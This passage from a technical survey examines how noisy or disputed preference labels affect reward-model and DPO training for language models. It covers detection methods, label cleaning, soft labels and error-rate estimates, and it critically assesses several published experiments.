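About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean gap. In one, with a gap of −5.86, the labeller had preferred "That's a tough one" to an answer that listed ways of studying for a test. To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set, which they sorted by gap into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the group with the lowest gaps. The method is thus fairly reliable for the highest and lowest gaps but nearly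 useless for gaps near zero.

They also divided the training data into ten equal parts by gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two parts made those parts useful for training. This shows that the labels contradict the majority pattern, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because a group of labellers with consistent but unusual tastes would produce the same result.

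They trained reward models using the gaps in four ways, three of which flipped or softened doubtful labels, and then trained a language model against each reward model with PPO. GPT-4-turbo judged all four language models clearly better than the baseline on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpful ones. The fourth method left every label unchanged and only adjusted the loss according to the gap, so correcting labels can't explain the whole improvement.

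### Committees and AI judges

A reward model trained on a faulty dataset may learn its faults, but models trained on other data avoid this problem. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) introduced a committee of public reward models, each of which votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used six models and two alternative rules. One flags a pair if more than half of the models vote against its label, and the other flags it only if all six do.

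Suppose that each of the six models is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires at least four votes against a label would then flag 90% of flipped labels and 1.7% of correct ones. The unanimous rule would flag almost no correct labels, but it would find only 26% of the flipped ones. If the models all make the same errors, though, six votes provide no more information than one.

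The independence of the committee's models is doubtful. Yeh and Li chose them from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard share a base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data.

An AI judge is simpler to use. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both answers, in random order to reduce any preference for the first, and treated the label as wrong if the rejected answer scored higher. If models choose at random between two bad answers, a single judge votes against the label 50% of the time, while at least four models in a committee of six do so 34% of the time. Under the majority rule, it therefore doesn't follow that a committee deals better with such pairs, as Yeh and Li suggest, because its votes split and it is more likely to remove them.

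Liang and colleagues object to outside judges in general because they are expensive and their rewards may generalize badly to new data. This is one reason ROPO filters pairs by the training model's own loss.

### PerpCorrect: a detector trained on a few clean pairs

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, start from about 50 pairs whose labels they know to be right. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For each pair it calculates

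$$D = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x,y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x,y_l),$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}(x,y)$ is the perplexity of the prompt and answer together. A positive $D$ means that the model finds the rejected answer more probable.

With a model that has had no preference training, $D$ is centred near zero for correct and flipped pairs alike, so it can't separate them. PerpCorrect therefore works in rounds:

1. It trains a separate copy of the model, the surrogate, on the clean pairs with DPO.
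2. It computes $D$ for the whole noisy dataset and fits two bell curves to the values, one centred at $-\mu$ for correct pairs and one at $+\mu$ for flipped pairs. The relative size of the second curve gives an estimate of the flip rate, $\varepsilon$.
3. It adds the most extreme pairs to the surrogate's training data, those with very high values of $D$ after flipping their labels. It then returns to the second step, with a slightly larger share of the data each time.
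4. It relabels every pair whose $D$ lies above the point where the two curves cross, using the round in which they overlapped least.

(The paper states the last test the wrong way round, but its definition of $D$ makes the intended direction clear.) If both curves have standard deviation $\sigma$, they cross at

$$\tau = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is above zero whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so PerpCorrect flips a label only if the surrogate clearly favours the opposite one, which is sensible when most labels are right. A developer can estimate the flip rate after cleaning from the remaining overlap between the curves and enter it into rDPO.

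Kong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 12,066 single-turn pairs from Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's dialogue data, with 10% to 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. They measured "reward accuracy", which they describe as how often the trained model's output wins against the chosen answers in the test set.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
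| cDPO | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |

When up to 30% of labels were flipped, PerpCorrect beat rDPO by less than two points. Its advantage was larger on OASST1, a more varied set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. With the small model phi-2 and 40% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect reached 68.5% on OASST1, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 45.2% for rDPO.

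The results also support the claim that clean data helps every training method. With 40% of the labels flipped on Golden HH, PerpCorrect raised IPO from 61.6% to 97.6% and SLiC from 58.6% to 94.6%. It even raised rDPO from 90.5% to 95.7%, though rDPO did slightly better without it when 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped.

But random flips are unusually easy for this detector to find. Reversing a label changes the sign of $D$, so injected flips produce the mirror-image curve that PerpCorrect is designed to detect. If real errors fall mostly on close pairs, their $D$ values would cluster near zero instead. The scores near 98% also suggest that the better answers in Golden HH are easy to recognize.

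Accuracy with PerpCorrect depends heavily on the number of clean pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 81.4% with ten clean pairs, 88.3% with twenty and 95.4% with fifty. With twenty or fewer, PerpCorrect did worse than rDPO. Cleaning also doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to 24.

### Removal and relabelling compared

After finding a suspicious pair, a developer can delete it or relabel it by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Relabelling requires a much better detector, though it seems to waste less data.

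If 25 of 100 pairs are flipped and a detector is right 80% of the time on both flipped and correct pairs, it flags 20 of the flipped pairs and, by mistake, 15 of the correct ones. Only 57% of the 35 flagged pairs are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 65, of which 5 (7.7%) are flipped. Relabelling them keeps all 100 pairs but leaves 20% flipped, because the 5 missed flips remain and the 15 correct pairs flagged by mistake become flipped.

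Relabelling with a detector that is 80% accurate leaves 20% of the labels wrong, whatever the original rate was, because it amounts to replacing all the labels with the detector's own. If only 15% of the labels had been wrong, relabelling would have made the dataset worse.

Removal costs data, so the flip rate alone doesn't settle the comparison. The theory behind rDPO values $n$ pairs with flip rate $\varepsilon$ at about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean pairs, which gives:

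| Treatment of flagged pairs | Pairs left | Flip rate | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Relabel | 100 | 20% | 36 |
| Remove | 65 | 7.7% | 47 |
| A person checks each one | 100 | 5% | 81 |

The last row assumes that the person is always right. With 25% of labels flipped, relabelling becomes a better choice than removal once the detector's accuracy reaches about 88%. All these figures assume that the detector's errors are random.

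A developer can also choose a treatment for each pair. Flipping the label makes sense where the reward gap is strongly negative, and *PLC-DPO* has a separate category for ties, which need neither the original label nor the flipped one.

Yeh and Li found that removing bad pairs generally produced better models than flipping their labels. Part of the reason is that many bad pairs have problems other than a reversed label, which swapping the answers doesn't fix. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* identifies six sources of unreliable feedback in HH-RLHF, including pairs in which both answers give harmful advice and pairs whose labellers disagree only about how serious a fault is. Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged pairs from another dataset and found many with poor prompts, such as a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data.

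### People for the doubtful pairs

The table suggests using models to sort the data and people to check the uncertain pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a procedure of this kind at Microsoft. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks them by reward gap. The procedure keeps pairs with large positive gaps and flips those with the most negative gaps, which are about as large in magnitude as the largest positive ones. People label pairs starting just above the flipped ones in the ranking. The corrected data then train a new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

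On HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, this procedure matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. DPO models trained on the resulting labels outperformed models trained on the full human labels. This could be because the procedure corrected errors in the human labels, or because the evaluation favoured the language model's preferences.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied the idea to 40 million public preference pairs. In the first stage, people verified some labels, and the researchers looked for unverified pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. Several language models then labelled these pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. The second stage was automated. It accepted labels that matched the reward model's predictions and sent the others to the language models. A reward model trained only on human-verified pairs provided a further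 check.

The researchers tested the parts separately in the first round by scoring reward models on a set of benchmarks. Cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points, and cleaning by people added 2.3. Adding the human-verified examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone.

The kind of human review mattered as much as having it at all. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, so a hurried human check is apparently worth little more than a machine's. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, and to 3.2 when they had search engines, code execution and other tools as well.

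The project is also evidence against a general rule that removal beats relabelling, because flipping the labels of pairs that the pipeline had discarded improved the reward models at every stage. This is consistent with the calculation above, since several checks together may well exceed 88% accuracy. However, the scores are for reward models, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a DPO model would gain.

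### Inherited errors and lost minority labels

A detector trained on noisy data can average out random flips, but it learns biased ones. In the earlier example of a judge who reverses many labels that favour short answers, only 36 of the 100 recorded labels favour the better, shorter answer. Ten reward models trained on these data will all learn to prefer the long answer and flag those 36 labels as wrong, although the judge reversed none of them. Removing them leaves 64 labels, all for the worse answer, and training more reward models wouldn't help.

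PerpCorrect's clean pairs offer some protection if they include cases that would reveal the bias. The second stage of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline is more vulnerable, because it can accept a label without another check if the label shares the reward model's bias.

Cleaning can also do damage when no labels are wrong. If 73% of people prefer the shorter summary, a reward model that learns this correctly will score the chosen summary below the rejected one in the other 27% of labels. Removing those labels discards the evidence that the preference was moderate, along with some records of what a minority wanted. The preference then looks unanimous, and DPO has no finite best margin. Cleaning can remove difficult pairs too. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the pairs a judge finds hard are often the ones that matter most for adapting a model to a specialized task, so they send such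 pairs to people instead of deleting them.

These losses may not appear in the results, because the model that judges the outcome often resembles the detector. If both score long answers higher, deleting labels that favour short ones will raise the measured win rate. Yeh and Li used GPT-4o both as a detector and as the judge of the trained models, though they also scored answers with a separate reward model and compared GPT-4o with human judgments on 50 examples. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), automatic scores agreed with human labels on about 68% of 5,200 pairs, and where the two disagreed, training on the automatic labels gave better results. Either the human labels were wrong on those pairs or the evaluation had the same biases as the automatic scores. To find out which, researchers would need pairs whose labels people had verified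 independently. Yeh and Li propose building such a set because, without one, they could not count the wrong labels each detector missed or the good ones it removed.

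## How many labels are wrong, and whether disagreement is error

One view holds that many disputed labels are accurate, because people want different things from an answer and sometimes two answers are equally good. Calling one of the labels wrong assumes a single right choice, which may not exist. Methods that correct the loss, reweight pairs or clean the data instead treat a disputed label as a probable mistake.

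One pair in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, contains two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A reader who wants guidance and a reader in a hurry will choose differently, and neither has made an error.

### What annotators disagree about

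In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual annotators' judgments for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously available only with combined judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers call a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first answer was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

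To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table leaves out two that account for 5% or less:

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
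| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| False statements or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotation errors.

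The table is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because it lists reasons why a sensible person might have preferred either answer but doesn't show that the annotators had those reasons. No category covers careless labeling, since the last row counts faults in the answers rather than the labels. If an annotator presses the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result looks like a disagreement about length. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length or format, so it would help to know how often these differences occur in pairs where all the annotators agreed.

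The last row is also evidence against the conclusion, because an annotator who prefers an answer containing a false statement may not have noticed the error.

Annotators can also disagree without error when two answers are nearly equal. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators could call two answers equal, and they did so for 30.9% of pairs when ranking the answers and 40.8% when rating them. Gao and colleagues note that preference datasets usually don't allow ties. If annotators had to choose, picked at random when the answers were equal, and never erred otherwise, two of them would disagree on half of the ties, or 15% to 20% of all pairs. How the question is asked matters too. In the same study, ratings and rankings led to inconsistent preferences for about 60% of the feedback.

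### Soft labels and geometric-averaged DPO

If disagreement is information, the data should record it, for example with soft labels. When seven of ten people prefer the first answer, its soft label is $p = 0.7$. Majority voting would record only that the first answer won and discard the other three votes. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores illustrate this loss of information. The models predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points when annotators had strong and opposite preferences.

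*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) builds soft labels into DPO. The method, GDPO, replaces the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers with weighted geometric averages of the two:

$$\pi(y_w) \to \pi(y_1)^{p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}, \qquad \pi(y_l) \to \pi(y_1)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_2)^{p}.$$

It does the same for the reference model and ignores the constants that would make the averages sum to one. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the logarithms. After the replacement, the log-probability of $y_1$ appears with a weight of $p - (1-p)$ and that of $y_2$ with the opposite weight, so the whole margin shrinks by a factor of $2p-1$:

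$$L_{\text{GDPO}}(u) = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,u\big).$$

For a unanimous pair the factor is 1, which gives ordinary DPO. At $p = 0.7$ it is 0.4, and at $p = 0.5$ it is 0, so the model learns nothing from an even split.

The pull on the margin becomes $(2p-1)\,\sigma(-(2p-1)u)$. cDPO can also use soft labels, in which case its pull is $p - \sigma(u)$. For a pair with $p = 0.7$ and the same $\beta$, the pulls are:

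| Margin for the preferred answer | DPO | cDPO with soft label | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

cDPO and GDPO start out identical, then separate. cDPO aims for the margin that reproduces the 70:30 split, which is 0.85, and pushes back beyond it. GDPO never pushes back. It uses the split to decide how much a pair should count, not how strong the final preference should be.

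This makes GDPO an odd example of the fourth view. On an isolated pair, a 60:40 preference still has no finite best margin, and its margin only grows more slowly than that of a unanimous preference. With flipped labels, a long enough run would give weaker preferences larger margins than stronger ones. If 20% of soft labels are reversed, the best margin is $\log 4$ divided by $2p-1$, which is 1.39 for a unanimous preference and 3.47 for a 70:30 one. GDPO therefore depends on stopping training early, while the clear pairs still have the larger margins.

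The paper defends this choice by distinguishing between modelling preferences and writing text. A developer who always takes the model's most probable output needs the best answer to rank first, and a faithful model of preferences can get that wrong. The researchers demonstrate this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, a reward that rises linearly, and training data concentrated around actions 20 and 70. The model trained with cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most probable action stayed in a low-reward region with plentiful data. DPO and GDPO exaggerated the rewards enough to move probability towards the better actions. A lower $\beta$ would have the same effect on cDPO, so the example doesn't show that modelling preferences faithfully is itself a mistake.

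Soft labels also require several votes per pair, because with one vote $p$ is always 1 and GDPO is the same as DPO. Even three votes can easily be unanimous by chance when people are divided. A probability from a reward model or an AI judge can replace missing votes, but it is the model's confidence and may not match the share of people who would agree with the label.

### GDPO with flipped labels

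The GDPO experiments all used an AI model's confidence for their preference labels. Google's PaLM 2-L estimated the probability that each answer in a pair was better, and the researchers averaged the estimates over both orders of presentation. On the original pairs from TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogue data, most of these probabilities were either close to 0.5 or above 0.95. To get more moderate labels, the researchers created new pairs, including about 60,000 from Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as going to see a film. Each Plasma Plan pair compares a human plan with one from PaLM 2-L.

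For the flip test, they trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, after reversing labels at random. For DPO this meant swapping the winner and the loser. For the other two methods it meant replacing $p$ with $1-p$, so an error on an uncertain pair does little damage. PaLM 2-L then judged the trained model's plans against its own on 861 test goals. The first column comes from the main experiment, without flips:

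| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| cDPO | 76.0% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| GDPO | 85.5% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

The starting model's win rate was 47.7%. GDPO has the highest win rate in every column, but it isn't more robust to flips than DPO. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered GDPO's win rate by 4.4 points and DPO's by 3.6, so GDPO's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. GDPO was already ahead, and cDPO already behind, before any labels were flipped. Part of cDPO's disadvantage may come from the settings. The researchers compared several values of $\beta$ for DPO and GDPO but not for cDPO, then used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and cDPO and $\beta = 0.3$ for GDPO.

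They also tried replacing each soft label $p$ with its average over possible flips, $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, GDPO's win rate was 81.8%. But this version contains no false labels. The replacement multiplies $2p-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, which for GDPO is the same as lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.12.

Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. More importantly for the fourth view, PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results. In a check on Plasma Plan, its judgments matched human judgments 81.3% of the time. With only one judge, a model scores well by satisfying that judge's preferences, so the results can't show whether it serves people with different preferences.

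A variant of the experiment suggests that this measure barely penalizes discarding information about disagreement. The researchers removed every pair with a soft label of 0.8 or more, which left about 30,000 uncertain pairs. DPO, which treats each as a certain win, scored 84.8%, slightly higher than on the full data. cDPO fell to 68.6%. If most uncertain labels should be treated as certain, the case for recording disagreement has to rest on what users want, which these win rates don't measure.

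### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often open with the claim that between 20% and 40% of preference labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues make it in the first lines of their study and support it with a table of published results. They give an expert's preference as an example of the truth that a noisy label contradicts, but the results in the table measure several different things:

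| Source of the labels | Datasets | Reported noise | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% | apparently, people with each other |
| AI judges | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, TL;DR, HH-RLHF, Meta's internal data | 15–41% | an AI judge with people |
| Reward models | TL;DR, Stanford Human Preferences, WebGPT, Meta's internal data | 21–37% | a reward model with recorded human labels |

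Gao and colleagues attribute the figure for people to a study of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions, and describe it as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy. But most open-ended questions have no answer key, so the figure looks like a rate of disagreement rather than error. It also covers only one benchmark, and developers don't usually train on its labels.

The other two rows cover labels that a model produces. They are relevant when a developer trains on such labels, but they don't measure how many human labels are wrong. The upper end of the reward-model figure for TL;DR, 27%, matches the disagreement rate of the SLiC-HF ranking model described earlier, which agreed with the human choice 73% of the time. This disagreement includes the model's mistakes, the labellers' mistakes and differences of taste.

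Suppose only independent mistakes are involved, the labellers err on 14% of pairs and the model errs on a share $m$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.14\,(1-m) + 0.86\,m = 0.14 + 0.72\,m.$$

A disagreement rate of 27% then gives $m = 18\%$. Treating the 27% as the model's error rate would overstate that rate by half, and treating it as the labellers' error rate would give nearly twice the true figure.

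### From agreement to an error rate

The same arithmetic applies to two human annotators. If each errs independently on a share $e$ of the pairs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

| Agreement | Disagreement | Error rate of each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 19% | 11% |
| 76% | 24% | 14% |
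| 72.6% | 27.4% | 16% |
| 63% | 37% | 25% |
| 57% | 43% | 31% |

The error rate is lower than the rate of disagreement because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement. If the MT-Bench figures of 19–37% are rates of disagreement, they imply error rates of 11–25%, even with every difference of taste counted as an error.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) overlook this difference in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, the first version of the ROPO paper. They found agreement of 57–76% on TL;DR and inferred that roughly 25–45% of labels are noisy, which is about 100% minus the agreement rate. That would be correct if one party to each comparison were always right. If both err equally often, the formula gives 14–31%.

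The range of 57–76% pools agreement rates between human annotators, the dataset's labels and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, so its lower end may not involve the dataset's labels. Disagreement between the two models would not be evidence of how accurately people labelled TL;DR. The human annotators also judged only 200 pairs, compared with 1,000 for the language models, and with 200 pairs an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of more than six points in either direction.

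Comparing three or more judges could be more informative, provided that one keeps the comparisons separate. If judges $i$ and $j$ err independently at rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, their agreement satisfies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

With three judges, there are three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three error rates. Suppose annotators agree with the dataset's labels 76% of the time and with a language model 70% of the time, and the dataset's labels agree with the language model 65% of the time. The error rates are then about 8% for the annotators, 19% for the dataset and 26% for the language model. Averaging the three agreement rates would hide these differences.

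These calculations assume that errors are equally likely on every pair. If errors concentrate on difficult pairs, annotators make the same errors more often, which raises agreement and hides some of the errors. For example, two annotators who never err on one half of the pairs and err 40% of the time on the other half agree on 76% of all pairs. Their average error rate is 20%, but the formula gives 14%. A shared bias has an even stronger effect, because the annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

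Ties and differences of taste distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If 48% of pairs were exact ties, labeled at random, and annotators never erred on the rest, agreement would also be 76%, with no wrong labels. The agreement rate alone therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of wrong labels.

Some datasets combine several annotators' votes into one label. If three annotators each err independently on 14% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on only about 5%. The error rate for individual annotators therefore applies to a dataset with one label per pair, but is too high for one that publishes majority votes.

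### Audits of ordinary datasets

A more direct approach is to reread the pairs, as *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* did for a sample of HH-RLHF. Its annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Some labels were plainly wrong. In one conversation about date ideas, the user calls board games a great idea and asks for other suggestions. The original labeller preferred an offer to design a custom board game over an answer that suggested dancing, a walk on the beach or cooking together.

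The researchers then counted the causes of unreliable labels in two groups of pairs, those with low agreement between annotators and those whose answers the annotators agreed were both bad:

| Cause | Low agreement | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
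| Harmful advice in both answers | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 4% | 36% |

The 2% is striking support for the fourth view. It shows that when people disagree about a pair, a clear mistake is rarely the reason. But it isn't an error rate for the dataset, because the pairs were selected for low agreement. HH-RLHF records one label per pair, so that agreement is presumably among the new annotators. When a label is obviously wrong, the new annotators agree with each other and contradict it, so selecting for low agreement leaves out most of these cases.

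The other causes have different implications for training. One user asked for things to do in San Diego. One answer proposed Legoland and the zoo, and the other proposed shopping and craft beer. Nothing in the prompt makes either label wrong. Another user had just moved to a new city and wanted to meet people. Neither answer helped much, and the annotators disagreed about whether one was good enough to count as better. In a pair about robbing a neighbour's house, both answers gave practical advice. Even if an annotator correctly picked the less harmful answer, DPO would still make it more probable relative to the other, although the developer wants neither.

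Yeh and Li also count such pairs as low-quality data, so the share of low-quality pairs in a dataset can be much larger than its flip rate. They report that RewardBench drew pairs from several preference datasets and had to remove incorrectly labelled ones by hand. This confirms that released datasets contain wrong labels that people can recognize, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Telling error from disagreement

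*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Annotators' preferences and their errors fall into the same broad category, so a single label per pair isn't enough to tell them apart.

One useful test is to show the same person the same pair again after some time. A slip should rarely repeat itself, whereas a settled preference should. Suppose people agree with their own earlier choices 85% of the time and with other people's choices 73% of the time. By the agreement formula, self-agreement of 85% corresponds to a slip rate of about 8%. Write $s$ for the share of pairs on which two people's settled preferences match. Then

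$$0.85\,s + 0.15\,(1-s) = 0.73,$$

so $s$ is about 83%, and real differences of preference affect the remaining 17% of pairs. Treating all disagreement as independent error would have given an error rate of 16%, twice the slip rate. The test needs an option to declare a tie, because a person who chooses at random between equal answers looks as inconsistent as a careless one.

Knowing who supplied each label also helps separate disagreement from error. If an annotator's past choices predict their choices on new pairs better than other people's choices do, the disagreement isn't random error. MultiPref allows this test because it identifies its annotators. But predictable labels aren't necessarily valid, since an annotator who misread the instructions or always picks the first answer is also predictable.

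A label is a mistake by the annotator's own standards, rather than a preference, if they would withdraw it after learning more. To test this, a researcher could point out a false claim in the preferred answer, explain the task again, or supply a search engine, and then ask whether the annotator still makes the same choice. An annotator who learns that an answer is false but still prefers it for its brevity is expressing a preference. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments provide indirect evidence that such help matters, since human labels improved reward models far more when annotators had search engines and other tools.

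This last test also catches errors that annotators share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and found that a more assertive tone distorted how many factual errors people noticed. Annotators who are swayed by the same confident tone will agree with each other, and each will probably make the same choice when asked again. Checking the facts in the answer would expose the wrong label, even though measuring agreement or consistency would not.

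## How much performance flipped labels cost

The share of flipped labels in an ordinary dataset is uncertain, but researchers can measure how much flipped labels reduce performance by flipping some on purpose. In most experiments with plain DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowers win rate or accuracy by less than ten points. Flipping 40% often removes more than half of the gain from training. The losses vary greatly between studies, though, and much of the variation comes from differences in the data and measures used.

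### The study by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how much flipped labels reduce performance in 2024, using the gold reward model and simulated labellers described earlier. They trained a small T5 model on labels with uniform random flips and on labels with two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs, one of which depends on the labeller's temperature $\gamma$. They prepared data with error rates from 5% to 50% and repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

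As the share of wrong labels rose, the trained model's win rate against the starting model fell slowly at first and then steeply. Ten more points of label error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45%, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, which helps to explain why developers get useful results from very noisy labels. At 50%, where the labels are random, training made the model worse.

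The study's best-known figure is that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. This applies to the step from 40% to 50% noise, the highest error rate in the study, where the labels go from carrying some information to carrying none. It is not a rule for any dataset. If the win rate at 50% noise was just below one half, it was about 70–80% at 40% noise. A developer who cuts an error rate from 20% to 10% should expect to gain less than ten points of win rate.

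Part of the curve's shape arises because win rates flatten as they approach 100%. Uniform flips multiply the average training signal by $1-2\varepsilon$, which falls linearly, but a strong model can lose much of that signal before many comparisons change. If clean training gives a win rate of 95% and flips multiply its log-odds by $1-2\varepsilon$, the win rate is 91% with 10% flips, 85% with 20%, 76% with 30%, 64% with 40% and 50% with 50%. The drop between successive flip rates grows from 4 points to 14, though less sharply than in the experiment.

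The rest may come from the amount of data. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each prompt, from training sets of 93,000 and 160,000 entries, so at most error rates the majority of correct labels could outweigh random variation. Close to 50%, that majority is so small that random variation in the sample can push training in the wrong direction. This explanation fits Im and Li's simulations, in which the decline came at higher flip rates when there was more data.

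At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. This is surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should matter less, but the design made a difference hard to detect. For summaries, a temperature of 0.9 gives an overall error rate of 20%. The labeller then errs on 44% of pairs with a reward gap of 0.2 and 3% of pairs with a gap of 3. These errors differ a lot from random flips, but no kind of noise does much damage at a 20% error rate. At a temperature of 8, the overall error rate is 45%, and the labeller errs on 49% of the close pairs and 41% of the clear ones, which is almost the same as flipping labels at random.

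### Regularization and filtering in the same study

Gao and colleagues also tried two standard ways to reduce overfitting. Raising $\beta$ didn't reduce the damage from flipped labels and sometimes lowered the win rate on summaries. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered that win rate considerably.

The result for $\beta$ agrees with the theory, in which errors on close pairs already act like a larger $\beta$. The main experiments also started from a high $\beta$ of 0.5, five times the value Chowdhury and colleagues used.

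Filtering worked better, but only against some kinds of noise. For each pair, Gao and colleagues computed a confidence

$$c = \sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in gold reward between the better answer and the worse one. They then trained only on pairs whose confidence exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of at least 1.39, removed over half the data and still raised the win rate consistently under both kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much that performance fell.

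Against uniform random flips the filter didn't help at all, and it couldn't have. It measures how far apart the two answers are, not whether the label agrees with their order, so it removes flipped and correct labels in equal proportion. (A filter that compared each label with the gold scores would have caught every flip, but only because the gold scores define the truth in this experiment.)

The filter's benefit against the other kinds of error also depends on the error rate. At a temperature of 0.9, the labeller errs on at most 18% of the pairs that pass the 0.8 threshold. At a temperature of 3.9, which produces a 40% error rate on summaries, the labeller still errs on 32% of pairs with a reward gap of 3. The experiment also tested the filter under favourable conditions, because a developer has to estimate the gap with an imperfect reward model.

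### Several rounds of DPO

Developers often repeat DPO. The newly trained model writes fresh answers, a judge labels them, and the next round uses the latest model as its reference model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured what flips do over three such rounds. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 12,000 examples from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, with one epoch per round. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new answers, and Fu and Xue flipped a share of those labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared the results with the starting model's answers:

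| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
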